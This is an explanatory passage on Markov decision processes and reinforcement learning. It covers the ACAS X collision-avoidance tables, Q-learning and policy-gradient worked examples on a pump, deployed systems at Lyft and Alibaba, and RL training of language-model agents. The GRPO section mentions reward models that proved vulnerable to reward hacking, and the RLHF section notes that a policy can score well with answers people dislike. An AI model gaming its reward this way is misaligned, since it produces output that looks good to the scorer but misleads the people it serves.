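- The agent minimises costs. The largest is for a near mid-air collision, which means less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. Smaller costs apply to starting, strengthening or reversing an alert, and there is a small reward for ending one.

Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reported example weights from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA: a penalty of 1 for a near collision, a penalty of 0.01 for an alert, and a reward of 0.0001 for the message that the conflict is over. With these weights, an alert is justified if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. Castle pointed out that a system with no penalty for alerts could keep aircraft apart by alerting all the time, but nobody could fly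 with it.

Pilots don't react instantly, so the model has to track whether the pilot has started to respond. Kochenderfer and colleagues sketched a simple version in which a pilot who hasn't yet responded does so with a fixed probability each second. If that probability is one in five, the average delay is five seconds. The probability doesn't depend on how long the pilot has already hesitated, so adding whether the pilot has responded to the state is enough to preserve the Markov property. The policy can then allow for slow responses by alerting before the last moment at which a climb would still work. The model doesn't account for a pilot who no longer trusts the alerts.

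A computer on the ground solves the MDP by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, and stores the expected cost of each action in a table. The onboard system then only has to look up those costs once a second and choose the action with the lowest. In Castle's example, silence had an expected cost of 0.8 and levelling off 0.1, so the system would tell the pilot to level off.

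Using the table requires a known state, but the sensors give only an estimate. ACAS X represents this estimate as a set of possible states with weights. To choose an advisory, it can look up each advisory's cost in every possible state and take the weighted average. This is one reason to store costs and not just the best action, since there is no sensible average of "climb" and "descend".

The same shortcut works for the pump with the unreliable alarm. If b is the belief that the pump is Worn, running is worth 77.1(1 − b) + 47.7b and service is worth 64.4 in either condition, so the manager should service the pump once b is above 0.43. The shortcut takes much less computation than solving the POMDP, but it treats the state as known from the next step onwards, so it would never send an inspector just to find out the pump's condition. This limitation matters less for ACAS X, which gets a new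 sensor reading every second whatever it advises.

### Tuning and testing the costs

No one can directly measure how bad a needless alert is, so the ACAS X engineers set penalties, computed the table, simulated its behaviour, and changed the penalties where they disliked the result. They went through nine versions in fifteen months. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive kind that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The engineers then raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the instructions to climb or descend with milder advisories.

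To estimate safety, Holland and colleagues simulated millions of encounters from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. For every 100 near collisions that would happen without any system, 3.6 remained with TCAS and 1.5 with ACAS X, 59% fewer than with TCAS. ACAS X's own advisories caused more than half of the near collisions that remained with it.

The test for nuisance alerts replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy US terminal areas. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in those areas occurred during normal, safe procedures. ACAS X produced 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS, and 50% or 59% fewer alerts overall (the paper gives both figures). Both systems were tested on the same encounters with the same simulated pilots, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute numbers depend on how closely real pilots resemble the simulated ones.

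Kochenderfer and colleagues expected approval to be difficult because an engineer can read a rule and ask why it is there, but may not be able to make sense of millions of stored costs. Regulators would therefore have to gain confidence in the method that produced the table, in addition to the usual simulations and flight tests. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the American and European standards bodies finished a joint standard for ACAS Xa in September 2018, and the UN's aviation agency adopted it in November 2022. An FAA technical standard took effect in February 2020. Larger aircraft in the EU have been allowed to carry either ACAS Xa or the current TCAS II since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

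It is less clear how many aircraft use it. The Federation describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS II on airliners. But according to undated FAA slides from March 2022 or later, no manufacturer had received or even applied for certification under the ACAS Xa standard. The slides may be out of date, but ACAS Xa seems unlikely to be widely used in the United States, given what investigators were still recommending in 2026.

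### The height below which advisories stop

On 29 January 2025, an airliner descending towards Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS II gave its pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory. TCAS II suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb, heights its designers chose to limit nuisance alerts near airports. Wagner (2026) presented the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, and concluded that the system had worked as designed.

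The NTSB then simulated the same approach with ACAS Xa on the airliner, and the traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier. Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the extra seconds would have helped only if the crew had used them to find the helicopter in the dark. But pilots learn to obey a resolution advisory at once, so it is close to automation in effect, even though it is still advice and the pilot still flies the aircraft.

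ACAS Xa has the same suppression heights as TCAS II. When the NTSB lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. A developmental version of ACAS X on the helicopter, with the airliner's TCAS II unchanged, cut the risk by more than 50%.

So the largest improvement came from changing the suppression height, which the optimisation had not computed. Rosenkrans explains that the system applies this height during flight, outside the cost table. Below that height, the table's costs have no effect on resolution advisories. A designer could include height above the ground in the state and let the cost of an alert rise near the runway, but that would add a dimension to the table, and somebody would still have to choose the cost.

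The 90% figure covers only the benefit of a lower limit, and Wagner did not estimate how many more nuisance alerts it would cause. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, took twelve airline and business-jet pilots through eleven low-altitude scenarios on a video call. All twelve wanted to change the heights, and seven suggested 500 feet for the approach. They also warned that more nuisance alerts would reduce trust in the system, and that losing it would be "a disaster". All said they would have followed every resolution advisory, but no scenario included a nuisance alert, and the pilots knew the study was a response to the crash. Their answers therefore can't show where the limit should be.

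The pilots also noticed that if an aircraft descends through the cut-off during a resolution advisory, the instruction disappears, and a pilot may think the danger is over. Some recommended keeping an active advisory in place below the cut-off.

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to study lower suppression heights and, if they proved safe, to require them. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit on existing ones. According to The Air Current, the FAA said in replies published in May that it would update the standards and might revise the heights. It did not commit to requiring ACAS X, and promised its next update by 31 May 2027. In the meantime, NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reported that the FAA has stopped controllers near major airports from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and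 planes apart by sight.

Congress has not yet passed a law. In April, the House approved the ALERT Act 396 to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The amended bill would require the FAA to evaluate the suppression heights within 180 days, according to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The Senate had passed a different bill, and the main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. According to an NTSB (2026) simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

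*Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported that senators announced a deal on 17 November to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. There was no agreement on military aircraft, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that there was no bill text, so it was unclear whether the final law would require the FAA to evaluate the heights.

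## Learning a policy from experience

Value iteration, policy iteration and the linear programme all require the transition probabilities and rewards, which are often unknown. A designer can estimate them from data and plan with the estimates. Alternatively, the agent can use model-free reinforcement learning, updating its values or policy directly from what happens each time it acts, without building a model of the environment.

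For a small problem, estimating the model is usually the better choice. Rawat tried it on the two-state bus engine. With 25 observations of each action in each state, his estimates of the optimal values were off by 0.50 on average, and with 5,000 they were off by 0.04. All 1,600 models he fitted, including those from 25 observations, gave the right policy, though the example is an easy one because three of its four transitions are certain. In a simulated supply chain, an agent that learned a model and planned with it had costs of 8.00 per period by the end of 500 steps, compared with 6.61 for the optimal policy. A model-free learner had costs of 211, twice those of a naive ordering rule. Model-free learning is worth considering when the state has too many features for anyone to estimate the transition probabilities, but experience is easy to collect.

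### The temporal-difference error

Suppose the designer needs the values of a fixed policy and has only a stream of weekly observations. She could wait for whole returns to play out and average them. Sutton's temporal-difference method needs only one step. The agent starts in state s with an estimate V(s), acts, collects r and reaches s′. It can now estimate the same return as r + γV(s′), which is better informed because one of the rewards in it is real. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the new estimate and the old one:

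δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, by a fraction α known as the step size:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

For the pump that runs to failure, the values are 40.1 for Good and 6.8 for Worn. If a Good pump runs and stays Good, δ is 10 + 36.1 − 40.1 = 6.0. If it becomes Worn, δ is 10 + 6.1 − 40.1 = −24.0. The pump stays Good four times as often as it becomes Worn, so the errors cancel on average and the estimate stays where it is. The estimate solves the Bellman equation, although the agent was never given the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

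The value of s′ in this formula is itself an estimate. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step, but an error in one state's value can spread to others.

### Q-learning on the pump

Watkins's Q-learning applies the same idea to action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just collected plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent need not take that action, so Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best policy from data that another policy produced.

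The pump's table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The entries for Good stay at zero throughout to keep the arithmetic short.

| Event | Target | Entry that changes |
|---|---|---|
| A Worn pump runs and fails | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | run in Worn: 0 → 5 |
| The agent replaces it | −50 + 0.9 × 0 = −50 | replace in Failed: 0 → −25 |
| A Worn pump runs and fails again | 10 + 0.9 × (−25) = −12.5 | run in Worn: 5 → −3.75 |
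| The agent replaces it again | −50 + 0.9 × 0 = −50 | replace in Failed: −25 → −37.5 |
| The agent services a Worn pump | −5 + 0.9 × 0 = −5 | service in Worn: 0 → −2.5 |

The first breakdown makes running look better, because the agent collects 10 for the week and the cost of the replacement comes one step later. The entry for running doesn't reflect that cost until the second breakdown. Service then has the higher entry, at −2.5 against −3.75 for running. This order is correct, although both entries are far from the optimal action values of 64.4 and 47.7.

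The order could easily have been wrong. If the Worn pump had survived one week of running between the two breakdowns, its entry would have ended at about −1.4, and running would still have looked better. Without servicing, two breakdowns with a replacement between them take about fifteen weeks on average. That is a lot of time and money for one correct comparison in a problem with three states, so this kind of learning usually happens in simulation.

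Q-learning does reach the optimal action values in the end, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, its rewards are bounded, its probabilities don't change, and the table has a separate entry for every action in every state.
- The agent never stops trying every action in every state.
- The step sizes used for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n for the nth update of an entry meets this condition.

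If the step sizes shrink too fast, the agent can get stuck near its starting guess. If they don't shrink, chance events keep moving the entries. Suppose every entry for the pump is already correct and α stays at 0.5. Running a Worn pump then gives a target of 68.0 if the pump survives and 27.5 if it fails. Three survivals in a row raise the entry for running from 47.7 to 65.4, above the 64.4 for service, so the policy wrongly switches to running the pump.

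Learning from experience also converges much more slowly than value iteration. The error from random samples typically shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

### Exploration and what it costs

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest entry. If that entry is too high, bad results will bring it down, but if another action's entry is too low, the agent never takes that action and so never corrects the entry. The simplest remedy is an ε-greedy policy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and is greedy otherwise. With ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned to service a Worn pump still runs it one time in twenty, and half of those runs end in a breakdown.

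Companies limit this loss by exploring close to what they already do. Rawat reports that Meta randomly varied its usual advertising bids, with a standard deviation of 5%, to collect data for a learner that tunes them. Even that lowered performance on the affected traffic by about half a percent for two weeks. A Chinese hotel chain let its learner try random discounts only one step away from the current best.

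People can also quit an experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses phone apps that learn when to send a health message. A few badly timed messages may lead someone to delete the app, which can then no longer help them or collect their data.

### Adjusting the policy directly

With a table, the agent finds the best action by comparing entries. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the amount of a chemical to add, there is no finite list to compare. Policy-gradient methods instead give the policy adjustable parameters θ and change them after each step:

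θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The agent moves them in that direction in proportion to the return Gₜ that followed. Averaged over many trials, these moves raise the expected return. (Strictly, the move for step t also needs a factor γᵗ, which most programs leave out.)

Suppose the policy services a Worn pump with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p is one half. The gradient is then 0.5 after a service and −0.5 after a run. If the return is about 64 after a service and 48 after a run, a service raises θ by 32α and a run lowers it by 24α. The average move is +4α, which is in the right direction, but the individual moves are much larger and half of them are in the wrong direction.

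Subtracting a baseline from the return removes most of this noise. With a baseline of 56, the average of the two returns, a service changes θ by α × 8 × 0.5 = 4α, and a run changes it by α × (−8) × (−0.5) = 4α. The average update is the same as without the baseline, but every trial now moves θ in the right direction. Real returns vary even when the agent repeats the same action, so some noise would remain.

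The natural baseline is the value of the state, which the agent can learn at the same time. An actor-critic method does this with two sets of parameters. The critic estimates V by temporal differences, and the actor, which is the policy, uses the critic's error in place of the return:

θ ← θ + β δ ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here β is the actor's step size. If a step turns out better than the critic's estimate, δ is positive and the action becomes more probable. The actor no longer has to wait for the full return, but errors in the critic's estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction. People also use a variant of the policy gradient to train language models on human preferences.

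### Why learned values can run away

When states have hundreds of features, a table can't hold an estimate for every state. The designer instead uses function approximation, a formula or neural network whose parameters are shared between states. Experience in one state then also changes the estimates for others. Combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, this sharing can make the estimates grow without limit.

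A small example shows this. Suppose a machine has light wear, then heavy wear, and then leaves service. The reward is zero at every step, so the true value of both states is zero. The designer estimates the values as w for light wear and 2w for heavy wear, where the parameter w starts at 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the step from light to heavy wear gives an error of 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so the update multiplies w by 1.08. The step from heavy wear to the end gives an error of −2w. Because the estimate for heavy wear changes by 2 for every unit change in w, this update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that experiences both steps in turn multiplies w by 0.65 on each pass, so w shrinks to zero, the correct value.

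Now suppose the data come from a company that sells its machines as soon as they show heavy wear. The log contains only the first step, and every update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates w is about 2,200, even though every reward was zero.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. With a table, the value of light wear would move towards the value of heavy wear, which would stay fixed. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. On-policy data would include the second step. But large applications often need all three ingredients, so designers rely on partial remedies. A deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, usually computes its targets from an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. Meta's bidding learner used a penalty to lower the estimated value of bids absent from the records.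 In simulator tests, training was unstable when the penalty was zero or too small.

None of this restores the guarantee that a table has. Rawat warns that these methods can also settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. A designer therefore has to test the policy itself, because a training error that has stopped falling is weak evidence that the policy is good.

### Learning in a simulator

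A simulator returns a next state and a reward for any action, even if nobody could write its probabilities down as a table. Simulated breakdowns use up only computing time. According to Gazi and colleagues, training in simulation is enough when the agent can practise extensively in an accurate simulator and the real environment does not change much afterwards. An agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo met both conditions. It trained entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy in the same game.

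Some businesses can build a good simulator from their records. A shop's orders hardly affect how many customers want a product, so the shop can replay past demand and work out what any other ordering policy would have left on the shelf. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordering policy this way for Tmall, an online store owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. When a product sells out, the records don't show how much more customers would have bought, so Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time of day when the stock ran out.

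Physical machines are harder to simulate. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that friction, wear and sensor delays differ between a simulator and a real robot, and that policies trained only in simulation often fail on the robot. Similarly, a simulator that gives a Worn pump a 50% chance of failing will produce the best policy for that probability, so the designer still needs breakdown data to check the probability.

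### What companies have put to work

In the deployed systems that Rawat reviewed, the learner usually controls one component of a system the company already ran. At Facebook, for example, a deep Q-network decides whether to send or drop a notification, while a separate controller keeps the total number of notifications close to its previous level. For each decision, the system logs the state, the available actions, the chosen action and the probability of choosing it. Without that probability, it is much harder to correct later for the old policy choosing some actions more often than others. Facebook first deploys a new policy to a fraction of users and retrains it daily.

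YouTube's learned policy only selects candidate videos, which another model then ranks. In training, each logged choice gets more weight if the new policy would make it more often than the old one did, but the weight is capped. When YouTube raised the cap from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.5%.

The ride-hailing company Lyft matches waiting riders to free drivers every few seconds. It gives each possible pair a score and uses a standard optimisation method to find the assignment with the highest total. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, kept that optimiser and learned only the scores. The state is a driver's place and time, with some information about local supply and demand, and its value is what the driver can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving aside discounting and cancellations, the score of a trip is

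fare + V(destination) − V(current location).

Lyft's system scores a trip by adding the fare to what the driver can expect to earn after reaching the destination, then subtracting what the driver can expect to earn from the starting point. If a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225, a $45 trip to a place where expected earnings are $200 scores 20. The same fare to a place where they are $150 scores −30. The system updates these estimates by temporal-difference learning while it runs. Lyft chose a simple weighted sum instead of a neural network because it considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical component.

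Lyft tested the new method by switching whole regions between it and the old one, because two groups of riders in the same region would have shared the same drivers. Each block lasted more than four hours because most measures took two or three hours to settle. With the new method, riders were 13% less likely to find no driver and cancelled 3% less often. Lyft estimates from its own model that the extra revenue is more than $30 million a year. The 13% figure comes from a randomised comparison across most of Lyft's markets, so it is much better supported than the revenue figure.

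DiDi also feeds learned values into an existing optimiser. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that driver income rose by just over 1.3% in live tests. According to Rawat, the gain was largest in the bigger cities, and income fell by 0.7% in one smaller city.

Xie and colleagues describe a single neural network that sets Alibaba's orders for every product on Tmall, in more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The reward combines the percentage of days that end out of stock with the average number of days a unit stays in the warehouse, and one percentage point counts about as much as two days. The network sets a target for total stock, and the system orders the difference between that target and the stock already on hand or on its way. The design also ties the target to past and forecast demand. In tests on past data, the same learning method without this structure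 ran out of stock on 10 percentage points more days and held units six days longer on average. The structure also saved a good deal of time by ruling out obvious blunders from the start, since each trial of new training settings took about 24 hours.

A live pilot in July 2024 cut the time products spent in the warehouse by 9.5 days and the out-of-stock rate by 0.83 percentage points, relative to other imported products. But Alibaba had picked products with known problems for the pilot, and some of them might have improved anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, the reduction in warehouse time was one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in the out-of-stock rate. These smaller figures are probably closer to the general effect, although they come from comparing real results with a simulation of the old policy.

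*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. According to Rawat, the agent recommended temperatures and other settings to the existing controllers every five minutes, and control returned to the plant's usual rules whenever the agent found no safe action. The agent and the usual rules controlled the plant on alternate days for about three months, and the researchers compared days with similar weather and load. The tests took place in mild seasons, and savings were larger in cool weather, so savings over a full year would probably be smaller.

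These successes come mostly from a few very large technology companies, which have millions of decisions to learn from and can profit from a 1% gain. The hotel chain is the exception in Rawat's review. The chain's learner recommended only an average discount, a figure managers already used, and a linear programme converted that discount into room allocations. In a pilot at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with weighted averages of similar hotels.

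Rawat also found that many papers described as "real-world" report only results from simulators or past data. He gives no count, but one example is a study of share trading based on 1.5 years of detailed market records, with no live orders. The live gains in his review mostly range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while simulated gains range from tens of percent to over 100%. A designer who reads of a 40% improvement should first check whether anyone measured it on a running system.

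### Learning after release, or freezing and retesting

Most agents stop learning once they are deployed, and somebody retrains them later. Alibaba, for example, aims to retrain its ordering policy every six weeks. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward after release and its environment is too complex for any policy it could find to stay optimal. The environment changes both by itself and in response to the agent, people revise the agent's goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. An agent that doesn't learn from this reward performs worse than it could until somebody notices.

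Continual learning conflicts with the convergence conditions for Q-learning, which assume that the probabilities never change. If they do change, a shrinking step size is a disadvantage because the agent responds less and less to new evidence. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment in a switching environment where Q-learning with a fixed step size consistently outperformed a version that converged.

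Their main commercial examples are Lyft and Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day and releases an updated model about every two hours. It reported making 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But neither example compares continual learning with periodic retraining. Lyft tested the new method against its old matching algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning live. DiDi's results allow a rough comparison. By Rawat's account, an earlier version with values trained in advance improved various measures by 0.5% to 2%, about as much as the later version that learned live. This is weak evidence because the tests covered different cities and periods, but it gives no sign of a large advantage for live learning.

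Freezing a policy lets people test it thoroughly and know that the policy they tested is the one in use. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and that both are risky. This is a fair objection to freezing a policy and forgetting it, but it's much less convincing against freezing, monitoring and retesting, which is designed to involve human intervention. They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of learning, but would let the agent decide when and how to update, so people would lose the chance to inspect a new policy before it acts. They do recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy, and they concede that a faulty sensor can corrupt what the agent learns.

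Gazi and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns within limits during each deployment, then people analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next one. This seems sensible for health apps, since both the users and the technology change within a few years.

The choice depends largely on whether the environment changes faster than people can test a new policy. In Miami, Lyft's estimates of driver value rose on New Year's Eve and returned to normal within days, while a proper test of its matching method took weeks. Nobody could have retrained and retested a frozen policy in that time. A poor match also does little harm. Pumps wear out over months, and an unexpected failure can flood a basement, so a maintenance manager has time to test each new policy before using it and a good reason to do so.

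## Language-model agents as decision processes

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In a language-model agent, some of the text is commands, and the program carries them out and adds the results to the text. Such an agent could read the pump's maintenance log, query a vibration sensor and book a technician, even though nobody has listed the pump's states for it.

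Developers train these agents largely with policy gradients, which need a decision process to work on.

### Tokens or turns

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, sets out two ways to define that process:

| | Token level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt and all the text so far | the conversation, plus files, web pages and databases that the agent sees only in part |
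| Action | the next token | a complete response, including any tool call |
| Next state | the same text with one more token | depends on what the tool or website does |
| Length of a task | about 500 to over 30,000 tokens | 10 to over 100 turns |

At the token level, the Markov property holds because the state contains the entire history. The transitions are deterministic, and the network computes the exact probability of every action, which a policy gradient needs. The difficulty is the number of states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ texts of only three tokens, so every value estimate relies on function approximation. Also, most tokens are not decisions in any useful sense.

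When an agent uses tools, the text grows one token at a time within a response, then by a whole block when tool output arrives. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that these jumps make it harder for a critic to estimate values. Developers usually leave the tool's tokens out of the update because the agent didn't choose them.

The turn-level version is a POMDP. The agent's policy depends on the full record of observations and actions, rather than on a calculated belief like the one the pump's manager could form using the unreliable alarm. The network has to extract from that record whatever information a belief would have contained.

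*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's actions into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and structured commands, which query or change it. This division helps designers decide which actions need permission. But it classifies advice to the maintenance manager as leaving the world unchanged, even if she shuts down the pump because of it.

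The token level and the turn level need different discount factors (γ). At 0.9 per token, a reward 100 tokens away would count for less than 0.003% of its value, so developers normally set the per-token γ to 1. At 0.99 per turn, the first action in a 64-turn task would still get 53% of the final reward.

### Training on human preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn the reward from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first trained a language model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. They then collected comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the standard version, its prediction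 depends on the difference between two scores, and a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model towards answers with high scores.

The last stage has this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ∥ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that the policy π gives, r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers from π. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that moves too far from π₀ can score well with answers that people dislike.

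The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a vague answer and a precise one equally often, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the precise answer 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the time. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the answer's score.

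This is a very small MDP. Lambert notes that each episode has one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. The objective therefore does not account for what the reader does afterwards. If raters like a confident recommendation to keep running a Worn pump, that recommendation gets a high reward immediately, and a breakdown two weeks later does not change the reward.

### Checkable outcomes and group comparison

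For some tasks, a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

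Suppose the question is how many weeks a new pump lasts on average if nobody services it, and the checker accepts only 7. GRPO then works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question, in this case 7, 5, 10 and 7.
2. The checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both are 0.5, so the four results are +1, −1, −1 and +1. These are the advantages, which measure how much better each answer did than the group.
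4. The program adjusts the network to make every token in the two correct answers more probable and every token in the two wrong answers less probable.
5. It repeats the procedure with new questions and fresh answers from the updated model.

The group's mean is a baseline, like the 56 in the earlier pump example, but the program calculates it from the other answers instead of using a critic. This saves the memory and computation needed to train another large network.

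In step 4, the program keeps the changes small. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A token in an answer with advantage A contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct answer that started at a probability of 0.5 earns nothing more once it reaches 0.6, and a token in a wrong answer earns nothing more once it falls to 0.4. A KL penalty limits the total movement. DeepSeek set its weight to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could eventually go.

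Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Since the baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, this is good evidence that the training improved answers to this kind of question. The training involved no tools and no environment that responds to the model's actions.

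If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL penalty then affects the network. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups of 16. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that almost all answers get right or almost all get wrong. Lambert explains that omitting this division removes this bias but gives less weight to the rare correct answer to a hard question.

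Answer length causes another bias. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer. If the wrong answers "5" and "10" came after 100 and 400 tokens of working, each token in the first gets −0.01 and each token in the second gets only −0.0025. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) consider this even spreading of credit the main reason answers get longer during training. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model learning to use more thinking time. Both could be true, and observing that length and accuracy rise together isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

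### Credit over long tasks

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including tokens that made no difference and mistakes that the model corrected later. This works reasonably well over a few thousand tokens, but tool-using agents produce much longer records. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents repairing real software faults averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, with a single success or failure as the training signal for all of those tokens.

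Suppose an agent has to find the Worn pump among several and book a service for it. The agent reads the log, queries the vibration sensor, and then books the service for the wrong pump.

| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads the log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| queries the sensor | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| books the wrong pump | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The changes are temporal-difference errors with γ = 1, and they add up to −0.5, the final result minus the initial expectation. The change is positive for the sensor query and negative for the booking. If half the agents in a group succeed, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation assigns an advantage of −0.5 to every token in all three turns, so it discourages the query as much as the mistaken booking.

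The chances of success from an intermediate point are unknown and hard to estimate. VinePPO estimates them by returning to that point, generating several continuations and counting how many succeed. This multiplies the computation required, and if the agent uses tools, it also requires restoring every file and database to its earlier state. The alternative is a learned critic, which has to estimate values reliably from very long texts.

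Recent methods combine the turn and token levels. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate values for both complete turns and individual tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets the credit for an action and then divides it among the action's tokens, so that an action doesn't receive more credit just for being longer.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which can be adapted to pumps. Suppose a technician services every leaking pump and runs the others without service, no pump fails, and the transcript doesn't mention leaks. Perhaps the leaking pumps would have failed without service, and servicing the others would have done no harm. Or perhaps the leaking pumps would have run well anyway, and servicing the others would have broken them. If half the pumps leak, servicing every pump instead of none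 raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, but the transcripts are identical. Telling the cases apart requires restoring the same situation and trying both actions, which is possible with a copy of a software project but not with a real pump.

Zhang examined 42 of the methods in detail. Of these, 32 address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. Only 10 address hidden state, even though the turn-level formulation is a POMDP. The 42 are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ among the other methods.

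### Results with tools

The evidence for tool-using agents is harder to summarise than DeepSeek's single comparison. Zhang's survey includes 31 credit-assignment methods for agents, or for both agents and reasoning, but does not rank them because the underlying experiments differ too much. *VETTA* reports strong overall success on four agent benchmarks, though this is its developers' own assessment.

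The more useful comparisons are between assigning credit to whole tasks and assigning it to individual turns. By Zhang's account, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that a standard actor-critic method with one reward per task failed to learn effective policies over many turns, while their method with separate turn and token levels succeeded. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents trained on whole-task credit settled into repetitive behaviour. These results support the turn-level formulation for long tasks, but they don't show how large its advantage would be for the strongest current models.

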